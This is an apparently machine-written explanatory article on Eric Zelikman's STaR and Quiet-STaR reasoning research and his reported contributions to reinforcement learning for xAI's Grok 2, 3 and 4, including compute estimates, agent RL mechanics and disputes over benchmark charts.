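# Eric Zelikman's work at xAI on Grok reasoning and reinforcement learning

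## Who Eric Zelikman is and what they brought to xAI

Eric Zelikman is an AI researcher who works on training language models to reason. They are the lead author of two papers on the subject, STaR (2022) and Quiet-STaR (2024). From March 2024 to September 2025 they worked at xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which develops the Grok models. During that time xAI went from Grok 2, a fairly conventional chat model, to Grok 3 and Grok 4, which can work through a problem at length before answering. xAI taught the later models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Zelikman reports contributing to all three models.

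The career dates come from Zelikman's personal page. After a Stanford degree in symbolic systems and a year as a deep learning engineer at the bank Lazard, they began a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in September 2021, advised by Nick Haber and Noah Goodman. They spent one summer at Google Research and another at Microsoft Research. The page has question marks in place of an end date for the doctorate and a note that Zelikman went on leave to xAI in March 2024. They were a member of technical staff there, a title AI companies give to researchers and engineers of almost any seniority. In September 2025 they left and co-founded a company called humans&.

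### How a model learns to reason

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Some of that text contains reasoning, and the model picks up some ability to imitate it. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task repeatedly, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

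Rewards are easiest to use when they are verifiable, meaning that a program can compute them by checking the result, such as whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. The program doesn't check how the model reached that result. This is useful because models do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Answers are plentiful, but good examples of those steps are scarce because people rarely write them down and paying them to do so is expensive. If the model can write its own steps and a program only has to check the answer, nobody needs to supply the reasoning.

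### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a training loop on this idea. They needed a large set of questions with known answers and a handful of examples, about ten, with the reasoning written out. (They call a piece of such reasoning a rationale.) The loop runs as follows:

1. The model reads the worked examples and then each question, and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A program keeps the rationale if the answer is right and discards it otherwise.
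3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries again to write a rationale that arrives there. The program keeps the ones that do, and removes the hint, so that the model appears to have found the answer unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept. They go back to the original each time, to avoid overfitting.
5. The newly trained model starts again at the first step, until accuracy stops rising.

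Without the retry with a hint, called rationalization in the paper, the model stops improving because it gets no training signal from questions it can't already answer.

So far this looks like ordinary fine-tuning with a filter in front. The paper also gives it a reading as RL. Write p(r, a | x) for the probability that the model, given question x, produces rationale r and then answer a. The reward is 1 if a equals the correct answer y, and 0 if it doesn't. Summed over all questions, the expected reward is

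J = Σ E[ 1(a = y) ]

where 1(a = y) stands for that one-or-zero reward. To improve the model, training should move its parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, the gradient ∇J. Because ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient is again an average over the model's own attempts:

∇J = Σ E[ 1(a = y) · ∇log p(r, a | x) ]

A wrong attempt has its term multiplied by zero, so it drops out. A right attempt contributes ∇log p(r, a | x), the same gradient as fine-tuning on that text. The filter in step 2 is therefore the reward. STaR only approximates this formula, since it uses the model's single most likely output instead of random samples and takes many training steps on one batch. The hinted rationales are a worse fit because the model was given y before generating them, so they come from a different distribution than the one in the formula.

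In an example round with invented numbers, the model attempts 1,000 questions and answers 300 correctly. The average reward is 0.3, and those 300 rationales go into the training set. The model retries the other 700 questions with hints and reaches the right answer on 400. The remaining 300 contribute nothing this round. Fine-tuning uses the 700 successful examples. If the resulting model solves 450 questions without hints, the average reward has risen to 0.45, and the next round starts from there.

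Now suppose, still hypothetically, that these were multiple-choice questions with five options, and that the model could reason its way through only 125 of them. Guessing on the other 875 would yield about 175 more correct answers. The total would again be 300, but more than half of the "good" rationales would be bad ones that reached the right answer by chance. Zelikman and colleagues found real cases of this. In some, the model said that the answer must have the property named in the question, asserted that its chosen option had it, and stopped. When they sampled with more randomness to collect more correct answers, the models got worse, because more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. They left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

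For the experiments they used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and compared STaR with training on the answers alone.

| Test | STaR | Training on answers without rationales |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options) | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Adding two numbers of up to five digits | 89.5% | 76.3% |

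The CommonsenseQA score drew attention because GPT-3, about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. The GSM8K score nearly doubled, but the model still got almost nine problems in ten wrong. Hints helped on CommonsenseQA, where the loop reached 68.8% without them, but made little difference on GSM8K, where it reached 10.1% without them. The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. It failed to get started with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition.

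On their page, Zelikman calls STaR the first paper to train language models to reason in natural language on their own rationales. The words "natural language" matter because the paper credits Expert Iteration, a 2017 method in which a system learns from its own improved play, and work by Stanislas Polu and colleagues that applied the same idea to proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. STaR added a way to do this in plain English, checking only the final answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) still presents STaR as RL-style training by sampling and verification.

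### Quiet-STaR

STaR still needs someone to assemble questions and answers. Zelikman announced the second paper in March 2024, in a post that their adviser Noah Goodman shared. In it, Zelikman complained that models which teach themselves do so "narrowly", on "their own solutions to specific tasks", and asked whether models could learn to reason generally.

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) replaced the question set with ordinary text, in which the "answer" is whatever comes next. The model writes a short hidden thought after every token. Generating these one position at a time would be far too slow, so the method generates them at all positions in parallel, restricting which tokens each thought can draw on. A small added network then sets how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought relative to the one made without it. Early in training the thoughts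 mostly make predictions worse, and this network lets the model rely on them gradually. Training compares several thoughts at the same point in the text. The reward for a thought is the log-probability that the model gives to the true next few tokens after it, minus the log of the average probability across the thoughts. Thoughts that beat the average become more likely. Training was steadier when the researchers ignored negative rewards, so, as in STaR, the model learned only from its better attempts.

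In Quiet-STaR, Zelikman and coauthors continued training Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either test. Gains were larger when the model generated longer thoughts. Training on more general web text instead raised accuracy less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The thoughts made little difference on the average token and helped mainly with hard-to-predict ones, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs next.

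These gains are real, but they start from a low base. In another experiment in the same paper, Mistral scored 40.6% on a sample of 128 GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning and the researchers took the majority answer from eight tries. Adding silent thoughts raised the score to 47.7%. Written reasoning with a vote raised accuracy much more than silent thought did. Quiet-STaR also takes a lot of compute, because the model generates many hidden tokens for each visible one. A later method, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), trains the model in stages, ending with RL, so that it can return to ordinary next-token prediction without generating the thoughts.

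In *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI credited the model's reasoning to large-scale RL. For Grok 4, it ran RL on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with verifiable data that had until then come mainly from mathematics and coding. This approach is much closer to STaR than to Quiet-STaR, because the model writes its own reasoning for separate problems whose answers a program can check. But the scale is so much larger than that of a 6-billion-parameter model doing grade-school arithmetic that the resemblance doesn't show how much any particular technique from STaR survived.

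### From Stanford to xAI

Zelikman and colleagues released the STaR paper in March 2022, when they worked at Stanford and Google Research. Musk founded xAI a year later, so some press accounts are wrong to say STaR was invented there. Quiet-STaR came out in the month Zelikman joined xAI, but its authors list their affiliations as Stanford and a firm called Notbad AI.

The confusion is understandable, because Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, who shared first authorship of STaR equally with Zelikman, did help found xAI. Wu came from Google and took responsibility for xAI's foundation models and reasoning, reporting directly to Musk, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) also describes Wu as the head of the reasoning team until Wu's departure in February 2026. In Quiet-STaR,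 Zelikman and colleagues thanked Wu for discussions. Another link is Keiran Paster, the first author of OpenWebMath, who became an early xAI employee and an initial member of its reasoning team. A co-author was therefore already in charge of reasoning at xAI when Zelikman joined, but whether Wu recruited Zelikman is not on record.

In a one-sentence summary of their work at xAI, Zelikman describes themselves as "a key contributor to the pretraining data for Grok 2", then lists "kicking off and scaling reinforcement learning for reasoning" for Grok 3 and setting up the infrastructure and recipe for agent RL for Grok 4. (Agent RL is reinforcement learning in which the model acts over many steps with tools such as a browser; a recipe is the chosen mix of data, rewards, algorithm and settings.) Zelikman may be claiming to have started the RL work themselves or to have had a large share in starting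 it, because it is unclear whether "key contributor" applies to the whole list or just the Grok 2 data. They also say they led several experimental projects that xAI had not yet released, but they don't name any.

The wording survives in a copy of the page on another site; Zelikman's Hugging Face profile links to the original. Most of what outsiders can learn about who did what at xAI comes from the people who did the work, through personal pages, CVs and podcast interviews such as Zelikman's in No Priors' *Humans&* (2025). People write such pages partly to impress employers and investors, so they have good reason to describe their own share generously. But their former colleagues can read the pages, so it would be strange to risk a specific false claim. xAI's product announcements are of limited help because they are about models. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), for example, names no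 contributors.

### The Grok 2 data

The first item on Zelikman's list, pretraining data for Grok 2, is the hardest to describe in detail. Paster claims the web data filtering, the data mixing (deciding how much of each kind of text to include) and the ablations (test runs that remove or change one ingredient to measure its effect). On the page, Paster describes doing this work within a data team; on the CV, Paster claims to have "led" it. Zelikman could still have been a key contributor, since pretraining data involves more than web pages and Paster was not working alone. But neither of them states which part Zelikman did.

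There is also no public description of the data to check against. xAI announced Grok 2 in August 2024, five months after Zelikman arrived, and reported a score of 76.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 50.6% for its predecessor, Grok-1.5. Better data, more computation, or better training after pretraining could each account for some of that jump, but xAI did not say in the announcement how much each contributed. The model card that xAI later released with the weights, *Grok 2*, gives instructions for running the model but does not describe what went into it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry accordingly records no information about the training data.

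xAI has fought to keep things that way. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose their training data, arguing that datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A court refused the injunction, and by July 2026 the state was defending that ruling on appeal, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). European law did extract a summary from the company that same month, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). It gives January 2024 as the start of xAI's web crawling for that model, two months before Zelikman joined, but it covers Grok 4.5 and leaves open what went into Grok 2.

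## Grok 3: starting reinforcement learning for reasoning

xAI disclosed more about Grok 3, the second item on Zelikman's list. On 17 February 2025 Musk and three colleagues presented it in a livestream on X, and two days later the company published a written announcement. Besides the ordinary chat model, there were two versions that reason before answering: Grok 3 (Think) and the smaller Grok 3 mini (Think). Neither was finished. xAI was still training the reasoning model, according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), and Musk told viewers to expect "some imperfections at first".

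xAI wrote that it had trained both Think models with RL "at an unprecedented scale" to refine their chain of thought. Through this training, Grok 3 (Think) learned to backtrack from errors, simplify its steps and draw on knowledge from pretraining. On a hard problem it might spend several minutes trying different approaches and checking its own solution.

A model can learn to backtrack without anyone rewarding backtracking directly. Suppose it makes an arithmetic slip in the third line, corrects it in the sixth and ends with the right number. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks, and training then makes the whole passage more likely, including the correction. If the model had carried on from the slip, it would have scored zero. This could explain the backtracking xAI saw. But the announcement doesn't report how often the model backtracked before RL, so outsiders can't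 tell how much of this behavior came from pretraining.

Shibu (2025) reports in *Elon Musk's xAI Claims Its New Grok 3 AI Is Better* that xAI's researchers said on the livestream they had trained the model's reasoning only on problems from mathematics and competitive programming. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) later used the slightly looser wording "primarily math and coding". The researchers also said that the skill carried over to other tasks, such as designing a game.

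On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Grok 3 scored 75.4% with reasoning off and 84.6% in its strongest Think setting. That setting seems to have included many attempts per question, though, so RL may not account for the whole nine-point gain. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried the model for about two hours before release, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted his results in *Go Grok Yourself*. Karpathy gave Grok 3 the GPT-2 paper and asked it to estimate the computation used in training. It failed with Think off and succeeded with Think on, while OpenAI's o1-pro failed. Turning Think on also fixed its wrong answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. It couldn't decode a message hidden in an emoji, and it produced nonsense when Karpathy asked for tricky tic-tac-toe boards. These are only a few prompts, but someone outside xAI ran them.

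### What xAI withheld, and how far Grok 3 resembles STaR

xAI did not disclose the architecture, the number of parameters, the training datasets or the training methods, as *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out. There was no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its testing. Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok*, thought the most noticeable thing about the announcement was how little it revealed. "Unprecedented scale" came without a figure. xAI later said that it had spent ten times as much RL compute on Grok 4, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, but a ratio between two unknown amounts doesn't reveal either.

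It is unclear how much of the model's reasoning users could see. xAI called it "completely open" in the announcement, but Musk had said on the livestream that xAI obscured some of the thoughts so that competitors couldn't train models on them, according to Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok 3 reasoning model*. Mowshowitz used the model and described the chain of thought as fully open. xAI may have changed the policy within days, or it may have hidden some text without users being able to tell.

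With so much missing, a comparison with STaR has to stay general:

| | STaR | Grok 3 (Think) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning used in training | The model's own | The model's own |
| Problems | Questions with known answers | Mathematics and competitive programming |
| Reward | Correct final answer | Probably a correct answer or passed tests, since xAI called the data "verifiable" |
| Wrong attempts | Discarded, then retried with the answer as a hint | Not disclosed |
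| Attempts per question in each round | One, plus a retry with a hint if it fails | Not disclosed |
| Starting point of each round | The original pretrained model | Not disclosed |

The similarities between Grok 3's training and STaR are in the top half of the table, and even there the entry for the reward is partly inferred. The bottom half contains most of what distinguishes STaR from other ways of doing RL on checkable problems.

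Training methods differ in how they treat wrong attempts. If a model tries one problem eight times and gets it right twice, a filter like STaR's gives the two right attempts a weight of 1 and the six wrong ones a weight of 0. Many RL algorithms first subtract the average reward, here 0.25. The right attempts then have a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training pushes the model away from the wrong attempts as well as towards the right ones. Over enough attempts, both methods move the model in the same direction on average, but the second is usually less noisy. xAI hasn't said whether it used either.

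No source shows that Grok 3 used STaR itself. Some influence is plausible, since Zelikman and Wu were both at xAI. But *Grok 3 Scales Up* likens Grok 3 to other reasoning models that generate a chain of thought, a description that fits many models, including some from companies where neither of them worked. Grok 3's output was also very different from STaR's. Grok 3 could reason for minutes, whereas one worked example in the STaR paper, about where to put grapes before checking out, reaches its answer in three sentences.

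### The scores and what cons@64 means

xAI's main result was 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. AIME has two papers of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by exact match. The 2025 papers took place on 6 and 12 February, as *USA* (2026) notes, only days before the launch. That made it unlikely that the model had seen the problems in training. If xAI used both papers, 93.3% means 28 problems out of 30.

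Grok 3 (Think) also scored 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, compared with 57.0% for Grok 3 with reasoning off. The mini model scored slightly higher, at 80.4%. On the previous year's AIME, it scored 95.8% with reasoning and 39.7% without.

The AIME 2025 result used cons@64 (consensus at 64). The model attempts each problem 64 times, and its most common answer counts as its final answer. The more usual measure, pass@1, is the accuracy of a single attempt.

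The two can differ a lot. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Pass@1 is then 60%. In 64 attempts the model will give the right answer 38.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(64 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.9. A strict majority needs only 33. The chance of getting at least that many is

P(X ≥ 33) = Σ C(64, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(64−k) ≈ 0.93

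where the sum runs from k = 33 to k = 64, and C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right. So a model that is right 60% of the time becomes one that is right about 93% of the time, without any further training. (That this nearly equals Grok 3's score is a coincidence. Real exam problems vary in difficulty, and the model doesn't have the same chance on each.)

Cons@64 is often more forgiving than a strict majority vote, because the right answer only has to be more common than each of the other answers. If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer will get a strict majority in only about 4% of cases. But if the wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, the right one will still almost always be the most common. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the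 vote will be right only about 3% of the time.

Voting is legitimate in itself, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it takes about 64 times as much computation as a single attempt. It is also harder to define for code, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. xAI seems to have used its highest setting for the LiveCodeBench and GPQA scores too, but it didn't explain in the announcement how it combined the attempts.

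### The dispute over the charts

An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing its voted scores with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high). Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the AIME 2025 numbers:

| Model | Single attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
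| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Missing from xAI's chart |

With voting for Grok alone, both xAI models come out ahead of OpenAI's. On single attempts, both fall behind it.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, called the accusation "Completely Wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. OpenAI had published charts that mixed the two measures, but Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI did this to show that o3-mini (high) could beat the older o1 with a single attempt even when o1 had 64. xAI instead gave the extra attempts to the model it wanted to look better. Babuschkin's defence therefore justifies the chart's format but not the comparison xAI drew from it.

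xAI did include its single-attempt scores, so readers could find the problem for themselves. Mowshowitz called the charts "more or less cheating" but stopped short of calling them a lie. There was a further complaint about a missing competitor, OpenAI's o3, which was not yet fully released. Marcus, in *Grok 3 Hot Take*, mentions results posted by an OpenAI employee that appeared to put o3 ahead of Grok 3 on two benchmarks.

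The objection doesn't apply to all of xAI's results. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that, without the additional computation, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini (high) on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. It is a little odd that the smaller model also beat the full Grok 3 on single attempts at AIME 2025. xAI was still training both models, so their scores may not reflect what the finished versions could do. Comparing single attempts isn't perfectly fair either, because one model may use far more computation per attempt than another.

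Later models have passed these scores. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with 100% on AIME 2025 and 88% on GPQA, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025). TBPN Digest took the perfect score as a sign that the problems had leaked into the training data, which was much easier to suspect because the exam had taken place five months earlier. In *MathArena*'s (2025) independent tests, which don't use voting, Grok 4 averaged 90.4% on mathematics competitions and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91.3%.

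### Who started the work

xAI credited no individuals in the written announcement. On the livestream, Musk appeared with Babuschkin, Jimmy Ba, who led research, and Wu, whom Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3* lists as "Tony from the reasoning team". Notes on the event in Coconote's *Gro 3 Presentation Overview* (2025) describe Wu in much the same way, as working on that team. The press reports that call Wu its head date from Wu's departure a year later. They are probably right about who was in charge, but the accounts of the launch don't settle whether Wu already had that position when the RL work began.

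Zelikman describes their work on Grok 3's reasoning as "kicking off and scaling" RL. They joined xAI eleven months before Grok 3 launched, which is consistent with their having started the work. There is also evidence that the scaling happened. In its Grok 4 announcement, xAI wrote that while working on Grok 3's reasoning it had noticed "scaling trends" suggesting that much larger RL runs would be worthwhile. xAI didn't say who noticed the trends or who built the runs in which they appeared.

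Paster's CV entry for Grok 3 lists roles as a "founding member of the reasoning team" and a core contributor to the reasoning models, "responsible for training and data recipes". Paster also claims again to have led web data filtering and mixing, this time for Grok 3's pretraining.

These accounts are compatible. One person can get the first experiments running while another chooses the problems and training settings, with Wu in charge of both. Zelikman's wording is also consistent with Paster's, because Zelikman claims a recipe for Grok 4 but not for Grok 3. Zelikman's "scaling" and Paster's "recipes" may still refer to some of the same work, since a larger RL run needs more problems and often different settings. The accounts would conflict only if Zelikman meant that they had started the effort alone, because a team with a "founding member" presumably had other members.

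"Kicking off" could mean that Zelikman persuaded xAI to try RL for reasoning, wrote the first working version, or took on a project that Wu had already decided to pursue, and there is no way to check which. Zelikman also gives no start date, so the work may have begun before or after OpenAI released o1, one of the reasoning models xAI measured Grok 3 against. Zelikman may therefore have helped xAI pursue the idea before a competitor had publicly shown that it worked, or helped xAI catch up afterward.

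## Grok 4: reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, less than five months after Grok 3. In the announcement, xAI wrote that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. New infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times as compute-efficient. The company had also collected verifiable data from "many more domains" than mathematics and coding, though it didn't name them.

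This kind of data may have been as hard to scale as the compute. Wu explained on the livestream, transcribed in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), that RL needs problems that are checkable and hard for the model. Such problems become scarce as the model improves. If the model attempts a problem eight times and solves it every time, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward gives each attempt a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

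### How much the compute grew

"Pretraining scale" is vague, and xAI published no compute totals. At the launch it showed a chart of pretraining and RL compute. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, thinks the chart suggests that the two had become about equal. Wu said that the extra compute between Grok 2 and Grok 3 had gone into pretraining, and that between Grok 3 and Grok 4 a lot had gone into reasoning. This fits with xAI having used about the same amount of compute to pretrain Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk also later described these two models as the same size, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, but models of equal size can differ in how long they train.

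Accounts differ on the baseline for the tenfold increase in RL. The Information took it to be Grok 3, while Jimmy Ba said on the livestream that it was ten times more than "any of the models out there". Nobody can check Ba's claim because neither xAI nor its rivals publish their figures.

Suppose the version with Grok 3 is right, and that xAI used the same amount of compute, P, for pretraining Grok 3, pretraining Grok 4, and Grok 4's RL. Grok 3's RL would then have used 0.1P. These figures are inferred from the launch claims, and xAI hasn't confirmed them.

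| | Pretraining | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | P | 0.1P | 1.1P |
| Grok 4 | P | P | 2P |
| A later model with ten times Grok 4's RL | P | 10P | 11P |

RL compute grew tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but total training compute grew only about 1.8 times because RL had been such a small part of it. Ord points out that another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 5.5. He also estimates, mostly from OpenAI's published charts, that ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. If that holds for xAI's models too, Grok 4 came near the end of the period in which a company could scale up RL without much affecting its total bill.

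On the livestream, Musk made the much larger claim that Grok 4 had "one hundred times more training" than Grok 2. He assumed a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But if P is ten times Grok 2's compute, Grok 4's total of 2P is only 20 times. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 15 times as many. With the Grok 3 estimate as P, Grok 4 took about 31 times as many operations as Grok 2. To reach 100 times with Musk's tenfold figure for P, xAI would have had to use 9P for RL.

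The most likely explanation is that Musk multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL, which are different quantities. A more generous explanation is that he counted the efficiency gain, although he didn't mention efficiency when making the claim. If each unit of RL compute achieved as much as six units without that gain, the total would be equivalent to 7P, or between 70 and 107 times Grok 2.

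Whether RL matched pretraining depends on how compute is measured. During RL, the model spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, which leaves more of a GPU's capacity idle. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumes that training uses 15–35% of a GPU's peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a GPU performs half as many operations per hour in RL as in pretraining. If xAI's chart compared GPU time, RL may have involved only about half as much computation as pretraining.

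Epoch AI also estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 246 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU. That is equivalent to running 200,000 of them for about 51 days. But Epoch based this largely on xAI's statements, which it calls "often vague", so the estimate can't independently confirm them.

### How agent RL works

xAI also trained Grok 4 to use tools. Grok 3 could use them, but according to Wu it "was only relying on generalization" from other training and was unreliable. For Grok 4, xAI put a code interpreter, web browsing and search on X into the RL itself. One attempt at a task, called an episode, runs roughly as follows:

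1. The model reads the task, reasons about it and writes a tool call, such as a search query or a short program.
2. The model stops generating while other software carries out the call and adds the result to the text.
3. The model reads the result and either makes another call or gives a final answer.
4. A program, or another model, scores the outcome.
5. Training adjusts the model according to the score, as in other RL.

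In an example from the announcement, a user half-remembers a popular post about a word puzzle involving legs. Grok 4 searches X and finds mentions of the New York Times puzzle Connections. It looks up that day's answers, then uses words from them to search for the post. The model couldn't have planned the later searches in advance because they depended on the earlier results.

The STaR formula extends to this case. Let a₁, …, a_T be the pieces of text that the model writes in an episode, and let h_t be everything in front of it when it writes a_t, including tool results. If R is the final score and b is the average score on that task, the gradient is

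∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σ ∇log p(a_t | h_t) ]

where the sum runs over the T steps. The tool results affect later choices through h_t, but they have no terms of their own because the model didn't write them. This is the textbook form. xAI hasn't disclosed its algorithm.

The same factor, R − b, multiplies every step, which creates a credit assignment problem. If an agent makes 29 sensible searches and then misreads a date, it scores zero and training discourages all 30 steps. If it makes a foolish search and recovers, training encourages the foolish search too. Useful steps appear more often in successful episodes, so these errors average out, but only over many episodes. A developer can instead score intermediate steps, or train a second network to estimate the chance of success from each point. Either method can reinforce the wrong steps if its intermediate scores are wrong.

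Long episodes are also harder to complete because every extra interaction is another chance to make a mistake (talk published by AI Engineer, 2025). An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will get through 30 steps without an error only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

Agent RL needs infrastructure that single-answer RL mostly doesn't. A program can score a math answer by comparing two numbers, but an agent that runs code needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where its mistakes can't damage anything. Each attempt needs a fresh sandbox in the same starting state, and a large run needs thousands at once. Checking the outcome can also be slow. According to notes on Jack Morris's *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, compiling code and running tests at the end of an episode can leave expensive GPUs idle while ordinary processors finish the work.

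The episodes also vary in length. Suppose 64 run in parallel, of which 63 take two minutes and one takes twenty. If the system waits for the last one before updating the model, it uses only 146 of the 1,280 available minutes, or 11%. It could start new episodes in the free slots, but then it would update the model while the slow episode was still running. An older version of the model would have written part of that episode, so the formula above would no longer quite apply. Long chains of thought cause a milder form of this problem in ordinary RL, where there are no delays from slow websites and programs.

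### Who built it

Zelikman claims to have done this part of Grok 4, which he describes as "building the agent RL infrastructure and recipe". The infrastructure would include the sandboxes and episode scheduling, and the recipe would include credit assignment. Paster claims to have led the work on RL data and ablations while xAI scaled up RL "by over 10x".

Teams can divide RL work between building the system that runs the episodes and supplying the problems. *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues) describes an open model trained with large-scale RL and released with its RL frameworks, recipe and environments. An environment consists of the data, the scenario, the rules of interaction and the scoring, according to another talk from AI Engineer (2026). If xAI split the work this way, Zelikman's group built the system, while Paster's group supplied the problems and measured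 which ones helped.

The split must have left some overlap, because a recipe includes a choice of data and researchers use ablations to choose between recipes. Paster's entry also covers RL in general, so it may include both the agent training that Zelikman describes and the reasoning without tools.

xAI named nobody in the announcement. On the livestream, a presenter introduced only as Eric showed Grok 4 using search to build a simulation of two colliding black holes. This was probably Zelikman, but the transcript gives no surname, and demonstrating a feature is only weak evidence of having built it.

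### What RL, tools and parallel attempts each added

The best evidence for separating the effects comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists in subjects from organic chemistry to Biblical Hebrew. Wu said that Grok 4's score without tools rose from a single-digit percentage at the start of its training to about a quarter as xAI added compute. The larger amount of RL can't explain all of this large gain, because xAI had also widened the training data. RL also teaches a model to use longer reasoning, so part of the improvement comes from extra computation when the model answers.

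The effect of tools is easier to isolate, because xAI tested the same model with and without them. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the July 2025 scores:

| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 |

Without tools, the three models were within five points of each other. Most of Grok 4's lead came from its larger gain from tools, as one would expect if training with them had worked. This is the strongest public evidence that the agent RL made a difference, but it is indirect, because the companies' tools may differ in quality and xAI didn't publish a score for Grok 4 without the tool training. A model with web access might also find some of the answers online, and xAI didn't explain in the announcement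 how it prevented that.

Parallel attempts added a smaller amount. In Grok 4 Heavy, several copies of the model work on a problem independently and then compare their results. Musk said this was better than the majority vote behind cons@64, because often only one copy finds the trick and can then share it with the others. Heavy uses roughly ten times as much compute per answer as a single copy. It scored 44.4% on the full exam, 5.8 points more than a single copy with tools. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts* describes the 44.4% as a score without tools, but xAI's chart lists it under a heading that includes them. The 50.7% that xAI advertised is for the questions without images, and Wu said a single copy scored about 40% on those.

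Grok 4 also scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 scored about 8.6%. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, confirmed xAI's figure and said it nearly doubled the previous best for a commercial model. Outside confirmation makes the score one of the more trustworthy results from the launch, but there is no breakdown of what produced it.

Vending-Bench tests skills closer to those agent RL is meant to improve. In this simulation, a model runs a vending machine business over a long period, ordering stock and setting prices. Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694 over five runs, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for humans. Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, said on the livestream that Grok 4 kept to a strategy for much longer than other models it had tested.

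### Doubts about the results

Some of xAI's mathematics charts were misleading, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. They included results in which the model could run Python on AIME and HMMT, two competitions where students work by hand. xAI also graded Grok 4's proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad itself, without explaining much about how. Epoch didn't think these problems changed the overall picture. According to Epoch AI's *Grok 4’s Math Capabilities*, xAI had commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch's findings were mixed. Grok 4 set a record on competitions with short numerical answers and solved one problem that no other model had. It tended to rely on long calculations where a person would look for an idea, and it caught only some of its own mistakes.

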